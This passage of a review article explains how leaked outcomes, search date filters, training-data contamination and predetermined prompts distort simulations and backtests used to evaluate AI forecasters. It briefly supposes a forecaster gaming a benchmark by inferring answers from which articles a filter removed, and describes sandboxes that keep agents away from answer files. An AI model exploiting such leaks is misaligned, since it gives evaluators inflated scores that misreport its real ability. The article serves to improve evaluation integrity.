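# Avoiding encoded answers and overfitting in simulations of uncertain events

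## How a simulation represents uncertainty, and how answers get into it

A simulation of an uncertain event is an artificial version of a situation whose result the participants should not know in advance. Researchers build such simulations mainly to test how well a person or an AI system forecasts, and to study how people, states or AI agents behave when each one's best move depends on what the others do. Many of the participants are now large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to written instructions called prompts. A designer can give an LLM a briefing and ask for a probability, or can make it a simulated player by giving it a role, such as a general or a voter, and letting it act.

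A simulation is informative only if its result is still open when it starts. The result is no longer open if the forecaster learns it, or if the designer's instructions and rules determine it. A designer can also fit the players so closely to one past case that they are no guide to any other.

Designers accept these risks because forecasts are hard to test against real events. The ideal test is to collect predictions about the future and wait for the outcomes, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the wait can last months or years. Rare events supply few cases to score. History also happens only once, so nobody can observe whether a truce that collapsed would have survived with foreign monitors in place. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives these reasons for building a forecasting test inside Freeciv,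 a turn-based strategy game about rival civilizations. Researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play out the copy to see what follows. However, Freeciv worlds are simplified and the computer opponents follow fixed rules, so the paper warns that skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

### The parts of a simulation

In an invented example, a government and a rebel movement signed a ceasefire on 1 March 2024, and heavy fighting resumed on day 41. A research team builds a simulation that begins on the day of the signing to study whether the ceasefire will hold for 90 days, where "hold" means that no clash between the two sides kills ten or more people. With the simulation, the team can either have a forecaster read a briefing and state a probability, or watch AI models play the government, the rebels and a mediator.

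Either way, the simulation has four parts. The state is everything that is true in the simulated world at a given moment, including the rebels' stock of ammunition and the secret orders their commanders carry. An observation is the part of the state that a participant sees, which is usually small. The rules determine how the state changes from one day to the next, depending on what the participants do. The outcome is the result that the team scores, here 1 if the ceasefire holds for 90 days and 0 if it does not.

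*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) defines this scheme precisely for games with several players. In a world state *w*, each active player chooses one of its available actions, and these choices form a joint action *a*. The game draws the next state from a probability distribution T(*w*, *a*), which the rules specify. Each player then gets a reward, a private observation and a public one, and the cycle repeats until the game reaches a state with no further moves.

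Their main addition to earlier models is the split between private and public observations. In the ceasefire example, if the mediator announces at a joint meeting that monitors will arrive on day 10, each side knows about the monitors and knows that the other side knows. If the mediator tells each side separately, both know about the monitors, but neither can be sure that the other does. The difference matters because a rebel commander might hold back after the joint announcement but strike early after a private one.

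A forecaster needs only the observation. In ForecastBench-Sim, this is a world report, a description of the simulated world that forecasters see instead of its full internal state. One published sample has roughly 300 lines of tables and histories and six maps, covering the game up to turn 60. The forecasting questions concern turns 90 to 270. Lee and colleagues also ask about turn 60 itself, where the answers are in the report, to check whether a model's errors about later turns come from misreading the tables.

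### Where the uncertainty comes from

The ceasefire can be uncertain for several reasons, and a designer has to build each of them differently.

Some facts are settled but hidden. The rebels either have or have not restocked their ammunition, and the government does not know which. The designer writes the fact into the state of the world and leaves it out of the government's observations.

Some events happen by chance rather than by anyone's plan, such as a nervous sentry firing at a checkpoint. Kovařík and colleagues note that a designer can treat chance as an extra player whose policy is fixed and known to everyone, or build it into the rules, without any loss of generality. Small daily chances add up over 90 days. If a deadly accident has a 1% probability each day and always ends the ceasefire, the probability of getting through the whole period without one is 0.99^90, or about 40%.

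The rebels choose whether to attack based on what they expect the government to do. If a designer replaces that choice with a 30% random chance of attack, the government's concessions can no longer influence it, even though that influence may be what the team wants to study.

Players can also be ignorant of the rules. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave the standard treatment of this condition, which he called incomplete information. A player with incomplete information may not know the other side's payoffs (how much it values each possible result), what strategies it has available, or how much it knows. Harsanyi distinguished this from imperfect information, which is ignorance of earlier moves in the game, including moves by chance. Incomplete information had been hard to analyse because it seems to lead to an endless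 regress. The government's choice depends on what it believes about the rebels' aims, on what it believes the rebels believe about its own aims, and so on. Harsanyi solved this by adding a lottery at the start of the game that draws each player's attributes. Each player learns only its own attributes, but everyone knows the probabilities. This turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of a chance move, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

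Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, apply the method to a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet side may be "tough", preferring war to capitulation, or "weak", preferring capitulation to war. The United States does not know which it faces and assigns a probability *p* to "tough". For the United States, victory is worth 1, the status quo 0, capitulation −1 and war −5. Suppose that it moves first and that these numbers measure how much it cares about each result. If it backs down, either type of opponent will escalate, and the United States gets −1. If it escalates, a weak opponent gives way and a tough one fights, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−5), or 1 − 6*p*. Escalation is the better choice as long as *p* is below one third.

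The government in the ceasefire faces the same problem when it decides whether to answer a violation with force. If its briefing describes the rebels as people who will never back down, the designer has in effect set *p* to 1, which removes the player's uncertainty. Slantchev leaves *p* open and works out the result for every value. A designer can similarly run the ceasefire with several values of *p*, since there is seldom firm evidence for any single one.

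### Backtests and the Brier score

The team does not want to wait for a new ceasefire, so it tests its forecaster on the one from 2024. This is a backtest, in which a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The forecaster may use only information available up to the information date, here 1 March 2024. An AI model also has a knowledge cutoff, which is the date its training data end, according to its developer.

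The answer can get into a forecast when the model's cutoff falls after the information date. If the training data run to December 2024, they contain nine months of text written after the signing. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe how such text carries the outcome into a forecast even if the question itself never appeared in training. The collapse of the ceasefire, which settles the question, also affects later documents, such as a report on refugees in May or an aid budget in June, so a model trained on them learns something about the collapse.

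A model may know about a ceasefire signed after its stated training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues caution against relying on that date. Developers publish it to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee for testers. It may cover only the main stage of training, while later training on user data adds newer information. The model's release date is a firmer limit, unless the developer adds recent facts to the instructions included in every conversation.

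Researchers commonly score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding. If it collapses, the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. If it holds, the outcome is 1 and the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect the best score by stating 60% rather than exaggerating. A single score is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with a true 60% chance still fails to happen four times in ten on average. Evaluators therefore average over many questions or, in a simulated world, can run the same start many times.

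### Encoded answers

An encoded answer is an outcome that the simulation supplies or fixes, so the forecaster or player doesn't have to work it out. The answer can be leaked, meaning that a forecaster receives information about what happened that they should not have. It can also be predetermined, meaning that the designer's instructions, objectives or rules produce the result instead of the players' choices or chance.

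A search engine can easily leak the outcome of the ceasefire. The team lets its forecaster search the web but restricts the results to pages dated before 1 March 2024. One page is dated February, but its owner updated it in the summer, and it now mentions "the fighting that resumed in April". A search for the name of the border region also puts an old article about one small town at the top, because the town later became famous as the place where the ceasefire broke down. The article's date is correct, but its rank depends on later events. Paleka and colleagues found examples of both problems in ordinary search engines.

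A model can leak the outcome from memory without any search, and even a partial memory can inflate its score. Zhang and Stadie compare a model's forecast with its honest forecast, the one it would give using only information it was allowed to have. They assume that leaked information moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest value towards the true outcome. In the ceasefire example, the honest forecast is 0.6 and the outcome is 0. If *w* is one half, the model forecasts 0.3, and its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. This is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring. In general the share is *w*(2 − *w*), so even *w* = 0.3 gives 51%.

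An answer of 0.3 looks like a careful analyst's doubt about the truce, and nothing in it suggests that the model has seen the result. Leaks inflate scores most on surprising events, where a good forecast would be most impressive. If the honest forecast had been 0.1, the honest score would already have been 0.01, and the leak could have improved it by no more than that. The formula assumes that leaked information helps, but a model that had absorbed premature articles celebrating the peace might do worse than one that hadn't.

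Predetermined outcomes come from inside the simulation. If the rebel player's instructions read "You have lost faith in the ceasefire and will resume fighting before the summer," the ceasefire will fail, and the run is no evidence about whether such ceasefires fail. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), drawing on work by Li and Wu, describes the extreme case, in which highly prescriptive prompts reduce a simulation to a "scripted demonstration". By contrast, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of polarization among simulated users of a social feed, commits to open-ended prompts that do not presuppose an outcome.

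Keeping answers out of a simulation is harder than it sounds, because a player needs aims to be a believable rebel commander. One workable approach is to specify the player's aims but not the results. "Keep control of the border districts" gives the commander reason to fight or negotiate, depending on what the government offers. "Resume fighting before the summer" fixes the result, so the government's offers have no effect.

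Objectives and rules can determine the result as firmly as a prompt can. If the rebel player earns points for territory and none for peace, it has little reason to keep the ceasefire. If the designer raises the daily probability of a deadly accident from 1% to 5%, the chance of 90 days without one drops from about 40% to about 1%, and the ceasefire will nearly always collapse, however skilfully everyone plays. The players may still negotiate at length, and a reader of the transcript could easily attribute the collapse to something they said.

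Preventing leaks does not help here. Even if the team disconnected the search engine and used a model whose training ended in 2023, a 5% accident rate would end almost every run. A team may have good reason to fix a result on purpose, for instance to let officials practise responding to a collapse. Such an exercise can show how the officials respond, but not how likely the collapse was.

### Overfitting to a sample and to a setting

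Designers often adjust simulated players until they behave like real people in some set of records. A familiar risk is overfitting to the sample, which means matching accidental features of those records. Suppose the team has daily logs from 30 rebel units in the 2024 ceasefire. It adjusts its simulated rebels to match 20 of the units and holds back the other 10 for testing. If the simulated rebels match the 20 but not the 10, they have overfitted to the sample.

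The same check can miss a worse problem. Suppose the team arrives at the instruction "attack in the sixth week". It matches the 20 units and also the other 10, because all 30 took part in the same ceasefire, which broke down on day 41. In the next ceasefire, with different rebels and foreign monitors on the border, the sixth week may not matter. Overfitting to a setting means matching the data from one setting, including data held back for testing, while failing in related settings. A setting is the particular game or situation in which the behaviour takes place, including its rules, stakes and population.

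Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. If people with $20 to divide give between $6 and $9, a model with the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" can reproduce those gifts, and it will pass a test on any held-back portion of them. But the same prompt makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The prompt "you are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 data equally well and also carry over to $5, since it describes a motive that could operate in both games. The designer cannot reliably tell the two prompts apart by splitting the $20 data, however it is split, and has to try them in another game. Manning and Horton went on to run this kind of test with human subjects.

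For the ceasefire, the equivalent of the better prompt would describe what the rebels want and fear, and the team would then test it on other ceasefires, including some that held. "Attack in the sixth week" doesn't describe rebels in general. It also encodes the answer, because any run that uses it will end in the collapse the team set out to explain.

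## Forecasting questions and news archives that reveal what happened

A useful backtest needs hundreds of questions about past events, and documents from before each event for the forecaster to read. Either the questions or the documents can leak the outcome, and sometimes a question's presence in the test is enough to reveal its answer.

### Questions that only one outcome could have settled

Paleka and colleagues illustrate what they call logical leakage with a question someone could reasonably have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a tester who collects settled questions in 2025 can include this one with the answer "no". She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no", without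 knowing anything about her health.

The ceasefire team would make the same mistake if, in 2025, it added the question "Will the ceasefire last until the end of 2030?" Only a collapse could have settled that question by 2025. Likewise, only a signed treaty could have settled "Will the two sides sign a peace treaty before 2030?" by then. Any question about whether something will happen before a deadline has this weakness if the test takes place before the deadline.

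Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two datasets. One, by Halawi and colleagues, contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early and so required no forecasting. In the other, by Tao and colleagues, all questions had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% required no forecasting for the same reason.

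Leaks affecting this share of questions distort an average score only slightly. Suppose a forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.20 without leaks, and the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. Answering 3.8% of the questions perfectly would improve the average to about 0.19, and answering 10% perfectly would improve it to 0.18. That could reverse the ranking of two similar systems, but it could not make a poor forecaster look excellent.

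As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the testers could verify every possible resolution at the time of the test. The original ceasefire question qualifies because its 90 days ended on 30 May 2024, and by 2025 the team could have confirmed either a collapse or 90 days of peace. The question about 2030 won't qualify until 2030 is over.

The rule reduces an already small supply of questions. Testers want events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the day of the test, and this window has been shrinking because developers train each model on more recent data. If a question's deadline must also fall inside the window, most of the remaining questions require only short-range forecasts. A model that does well on those may not do well on longer ones.

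### Questions written from the news

Testers who run short of questions can have an LLM write them from news articles. Given an article from November 2024, for example, the model writes a question that someone might have asked in October. Dai and colleagues built a dataset called Daily Oracle this way. One of its questions is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. The answer is yes, because the model wrote the question from a newspaper report of the discovery.

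Nobody would have asked that question in October, and anyone who did should have put the chance close to zero. A forecaster who knows that the questions come from news articles would do better to say yes. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but rarely that schools in Washington are staying open, so questions based on news reports tend to be about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

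Generating questions from later news also leaves some questions out. In 2024, an investor could sensibly have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer is zero. But journalists write less about a company after it closes, so an LLM that works from 2025 news is unlikely to produce the question. The resulting test contains too few failures and barely penalizes a forecaster who ignores the risk of bankruptcy. Ceasefire questions might instead contain too many failures, because a truce that holds gets less coverage than one that breaks down.

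To measure how well answers can be guessed from a question's wording alone, Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. They trained it on the earlier questions in a dataset and tested it on the later ones, without showing it any news. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that a constant answer would be right half the time. On Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, such weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. On its four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, DeBERTa was right up to 80% of the time. When the researchers rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer LLM and better prompts, DeBERTa still reached 55%. It did much worse on questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus (55%) and Manifold (59%).

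A classifier given no news about the events must be relying on patterns in the questions. LLM forecasters may not rely on the same patterns, because DeBERTa was trained on thousands of answered examples, while an LLM in a backtest is usually given none. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any published result.

Dai's team and, in an earlier paper, Paleka both tried to correct the lean towards "yes" by slightly altering some questions so that the answer became "no". That balances the answers, but the altered questions can be as oddly specific as the originals.

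### Pages with early dates and late news

Most backtests with web search rely on date filters to keep out later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces how later information gets through these filters.

Website owners often update a page without changing its date. One forecasting question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but included launches through 2023. Financial records are also revised after the fact. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 can use numbers that no investor had at the time.

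The rest of a page can change even when the article's text stays the same. For the same missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing later, but a list of related articles next to it included a snippet about a launch in December 2023.

Dates on pages can also be wrong. For a 2021 question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one search result listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Some testers recheck each page's date after the search to catch leaks, but this page would have passed that check too.

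A page can reveal an outcome by omission. One question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, which mentioned no war. A reader can infer from the timeline as a whole that the answer is no, even though no single entry states it.

Later events can also affect the order of search results, as with the border town in the ceasefire example. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got an article on the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the American president. That article became relevant to the date only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. For comparison, the researchers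 searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and found little bias. They strongly suspect that later events influenced the rankings but can't confirm it, because outsiders cannot inspect how a search engine orders its results.

### How often date filters fail

To find out how common such examples are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had an LLM write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They examined 38,879 pages from Google, about 100 per question, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions.

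The LLM gpt-oss-120b then rated each page from 0 to 4. A 0 meant that the page held no later information relevant to the question. A 1 meant that it held later information on the topic that would not change a forecast, a 2 meant a weak hint, a 3 meant a major clue, and a 4 meant the answer itself. If a page hinted at the answer only by failing to mention something, the researchers capped its score at 3, because an omission is never quite conclusive. About a third of all pages contained some later information (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo). The table shows the share of questions for which at least one page reached each level.

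| Worst leak found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic, or worse | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint, or worse | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major clue, or worse | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The audit counts a question as leaky if even one of the about a hundred pages the researchers collected for it reveals the answer. A forecaster who reads only ten pages per question will therefore find leaks in a smaller share of questions.

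Mistakes by the rating model also add up over a hundred pages. If it wrongly marked 0.3% of clean pages as direct answers, about a quarter of questions would have at least one false alarm. The researchers checked 134 ratings by hand and agreed with 76% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. However, they chose the sample to include at least 19 pages at every level, so it cannot show how often false alarms occur among ordinary pages.

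Older questions leak more, since website owners have had longer to update the pages. More than 46% of pages on both engines contained later information for questions that opened in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how the leaks affect forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the stated knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, and for which Google had returned at least one direct answer. The model forecast each question several times, with different sets of pages. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages, about 74 per question. With only the pages that held major clues or direct answers, about five per question, the score fell to 0.108, which the paper's abstract gives as 0.10.

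The ratings were probably not mostly false alarms, because pages without leaks would not have helped the model so much. The median score with leaks was 0.014, so at least half of the forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the truth. A minority of very inaccurate forecasts must account for the much higher average. The model did slightly worse (0.129) when given only the pages that directly revealed the answer, perhaps because it had nothing to check a misread sentence against.

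The experiment shows how far leaks can lower a Brier score when a forecaster finds them. The effect in an ordinary backtest with a date filter could be smaller than 0.13, for two reasons. All 93 questions in the experiment had a direct answer somewhere in their search results, while 59% of the Google questions in the audit had none. The model also received only the leaky pages, whereas an ordinary backtest would mix them with dozens of clean ones.

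An effect of that size could explain some claims that AI systems forecast as well as the best people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, most such claims rest on backtests whose results nobody has reliably reproduced on large numbers of live questions. In May 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on the live questions that Metaculus gives to both groups.

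### Replaying three months of news

One alternative to a date filter is to cut the forecaster off from the web and give it an archive that nobody has edited since the events. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, *FutureSim*, which replays the news from the end of December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. They had first tried Brave, a search service with a date filter. In one run, with the simulated date set to 30 January, an AI model searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The search returned a fan page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists, even though the race took place after 30 January.

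The questions came from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. An LLM turned the articles into questions with short answers, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The team discarded about 97% of the material, removing questions that a model could already answer confidently with a search limited to June 2025. It also removed questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, since the official answer might be mistaken.

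Another check was for answers that were available earlier than they seemed. One article led to a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over the spread of measles. The body named Mexico in January. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, searched the web and concluded that an attentive reader could have worked out the answer on 11 November 2025, when Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only two countries were close to the same threshold. The team dropped the question because a forecaster starting in late December would only have had to look up the answer. In the end, 330 questions remained.

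These questions avoid the simplest fault of Daily Oracle, since "Who will be sworn in?" does not name the winner. But they still come from reports of things that happened, so each one is a hint that something did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the test, lost points because it often gave answers such as "no new appointment". A careful forecaster in December might well have assigned some probability to that result, but almost none if they knew how the team had written the questions.

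The archive contains 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, which the web-archiving project Common Crawl saved between January 2023 and March 2026. Each saved copy has a reliable date and does not change when the original page is edited. About 7.12 million articles are available when the simulation starts, and the other 244,000 arrive day by day.

Goel and colleagues searched the archive using keyword matching combined with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A model trained on recent text could bring back the ranking problem by placing "January 6" close to "riot" in a search set in 2019. The team therefore used one whose training ended in mid-2025, before any of the events in the test.

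The forecasters are agents, AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment on the researchers' computer, with no access to the web. It can use only the files in its own workspace and the article folders up to the current simulated date. The search tool also blocks requests for later articles. The dataset of answers and the program that runs the simulation are outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot open them.

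On each simulated day, the agent can search the news and submit up to five possible answers to a question, with a probability for each. It then advances the simulation by a day. The program adds the new day's articles, reveals the answers to any questions that have resolved, and shows the agent its scores. The agent can then revise its forecasts on the questions that are still open.

Goel and colleagues use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. For each answer the agent gave, they square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. If the agent left out the correct answer, they treat its probability as zero. They then add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%, and the Seahawks win.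 The score is 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10², or 0.725. An agent scores 1 if it is certain of the right answer, −1 if it is certain of a wrong one, and 0 if it gives no forecast.

GPT-5.5 did best of the five models. By the end, the answer to which it gave the highest probability was correct on about 25% of the questions. The open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored below zero in their standard software, which is worse than making no forecasts. In software designed for the task, with better memory and more guidance, all the models finished above zero. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least one half.

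Other runs tested whether the articles were useful. Without new articles after the first day, GPT-5.5's final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. When the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer came out, it reached 31.2%, about double its accuracy with a single search per question. The archive contains evidence that an agent can use, but the agent has to search persistently to find it.

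These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the models would be right on ordinary questions, because the team had removed many of the easy ones. They also cover a single period, in which a few bold guesses about connected events can substantially raise or lower a score. The sandbox can't remove what a model learned in training, so the team relied on events after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs.

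### Filtering the live web

Other researchers keep the live web and try to remove the leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four layers of protection. It searches Brave for pages from before the information date, and an LLM then checks the results for leaks. The system also limits the dates that its other data tools can request, and it blocks pages that record how a question resolved, such as the betting market the question came from. Brave's date filter is unreliable, as Goel and colleagues found, but without it the LLM would have to discard most of the search results.

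Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, use an LLM to filter every search result and page before the forecaster can read it. The filter has the question, the information date and the correct answer. It blocks anything that states or strongly implies the answer, and anything with a sign of a date after the information date, such as the date of an event in the text. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the information date.

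The researchers tested the filter on 61 past questions from FutureX, which runs weekly forecasting rounds on events that have not yet happened. They scored five models from 0 to 100, with and without the filter. Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, dropped from 69 to 35.

Some of that drop could come from the loss of legitimate evidence, but individual cases suggest that leaks explain much of it. One question asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which are plausible estimates from the previous day's trading. A date filter would have had trouble here, because sites such as Yahoo Finance add each day's share prices to a page with an old date.

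Chai and colleagues also compared scores under the filter with results from a live FutureX round in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92, and they conclude that the filtered test is a reliable substitute for a live one. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes from one week of questions and 11 runs of five forecasting methods, four of which use GPT-5.4. The correlation also shows only that methods with higher filtered scores tended to have higher live scores. It would be just as high if small leaks had raised every filtered score by ten points.

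### Missed leaks and missing evidence

To measure the filter's error rate, Chai and colleagues labelled 150 search outputs and 150 visited pages by hand, without seeing the filter's decisions. The filter missed two of the 26 search outputs that contained leaks. It caught all 41 leaky pages but also blocked 14 clean ones, which made up about a quarter of the pages it blocked.

Even two misses in 150 can matter, because a forecaster can run many searches on one question. If each search independently had the same 1.3% chance of letting a leak through, 20 searches would produce at least one leak about 24% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on two cases and leaks probably cluster in certain questions. One miss involved a question about which film would top the American box office in a week of March 2026. A page dated 2019 got through, and its summary listed *Hoppers*, the correct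 answer, first among that month's films.

Chai and colleagues made the filter strict because they considered a missed leak worse than a wrongly blocked page. An agent that finds a leak can copy the answer instead of forecasting, while one that loses a harmless page only has to search more. In one example, the agent had to forecast whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. The filter blocked a *Variety* article that predicted the nomination before it was announced, and the agent then found similar predictions elsewhere.

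The *Variety* case also points to a bias that extra searching may not correct. The filter blocked the article because its prediction matched the correct answer. An equally confident article predicting no nomination would probably have passed. In the ceasefire example, suppose two analysts wrote in February 2024, one expecting the truce to collapse and the other expecting it to hold. A filter that has the outcome may remove the first article and keep the second. An honest forecaster then sees only the misleading half of the evidence and scores worse than it should. A forecaster trying to game the test might notice that all the pessimistic articles are missing and guess that the truce collapsed.

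*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) raises the underlying objection that what an agent sees under this filter can depend on the outcome it has to forecast. Its own test, FABENCH, checks web pages against the information date and withholds the answer from the filter. Withholding the answer removes the bias but probably makes some leaks harder to catch. For example, the filter could pass an undated sentence that mentions "the April fighting" because it lacks the information to recognize that the phrase reveals how a ceasefire ended.

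Paleka and colleagues point out that filters can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a newspaper confidently reported in February that the truce would hold, then added a paragraph about the collapse in April. Any good filter will now block the page. A forecaster on 1 March 2024 would have read the original version and might have been misled, but the forecaster in the backtest never sees it. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in the *Variety* case, and no one has measured which is larger.

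A frozen archive avoids both distortions because it keeps the February article as it first appeared and applies the same date limit to every page, whatever the outcome. But it can lack useful material. The FutureSim archive, for example, has no social media posts. When Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's forecasts on the Nepal question with prices on Polymarket, a betting site, the model's forecasts moved in the same direction as the market but somewhat later, and they attribute the delay to the missing posts. Share prices and government statistics also often appear on web pages outside a news archive. A low score may therefore reflect poor forecasting or a lack of material.

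The choice of documents in an archive can also reveal what happened. If the ceasefire team gathered its documents in 2025 by searching for the background to the collapse, the collection would be full of early warnings that few people noticed at the time. FABENCH avoids this by using a news archive collected independently of the questions, as does FutureSim with its Common Crawl archive.

El Lahib and colleagues describe a compromise by the company FutureSearch, which saves copies of web pages before a question resolves. Its forecasters search with today's Google but can open only the saved copies. These copies cover much more than a news archive does, and they exclude later edits. However, the order of Google's results can still reflect later events.

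## AI models that already know the outcome

An AI forecaster without web access may still have learned in training how an event ended.

A model can infer the outcome from later reports of its consequences, such as the refugee report in the ceasefire example, even if it never read about the outcome directly. Zhang and Stadie call this evidence leakage, as distinct from answer leakage, in which the model has memorized the outcome itself. The usual tests for contamination look for copies of test questions in the training data, so they largely miss evidence leakage.

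### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Testing a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff may not prevent it from knowing the outcomes, because developers don't publish that date as a guarantee. Paleka and colleagues give an example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct occasion, a summit in San Francisco. Nobody had announced the meeting before 8 November, which was after the model's stated cutoff.

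The example shows that asking a model what information it has is a poor test, because the same model first answered that it had none about the meeting and then described it. The example does not prove that the model's training data included later text. The press was already discussing a possible visit in October, so the date could have been a guess.

A model's standing instructions can also contain facts from after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, ran a model with a cutoff of November 2024, and its instructions reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. Anyone who ran a backtest through Claude.ai would have given the model that fact with every question.

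Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. But developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so that gap may extend to the release date. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff, so the release date is the only limit testers can use for their models.

### Telling a model to forget

These precautions leave few questions to test on, so some researchers use older questions and tell the model to ignore everything after the information date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an instruction changes a model's answers. It tried two versions of the instruction on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with three sets of questions.

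One set contained 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who is president of the United States as of 2022. Another covered 303 words that were new or had changed meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for instance, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock and not the video app. The remaining 689 questions were about events that a later event had changed. A model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020. If it answers 2021, the actual year, it is using knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.

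The instruction worked on about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the words, but on only 19.2% of the altered events. The figure for words is generous, because Gao and colleagues counted any shift towards the older meaning as a success. Forecasting questions most resemble the altered events, because they usually don't mention the information the model should ignore. According to the paper, one possible reason for the failures is that some training text has no date, which would make it hard for a model to tell what to ignore.

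*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on forecasts. The researchers gave nine models 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments (477 in the abstract) and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among the nine models, so every model could have learned the outcomes. The rest had resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have known them. The researchers expected the models to score about equally well on both groups if the instruction worked.

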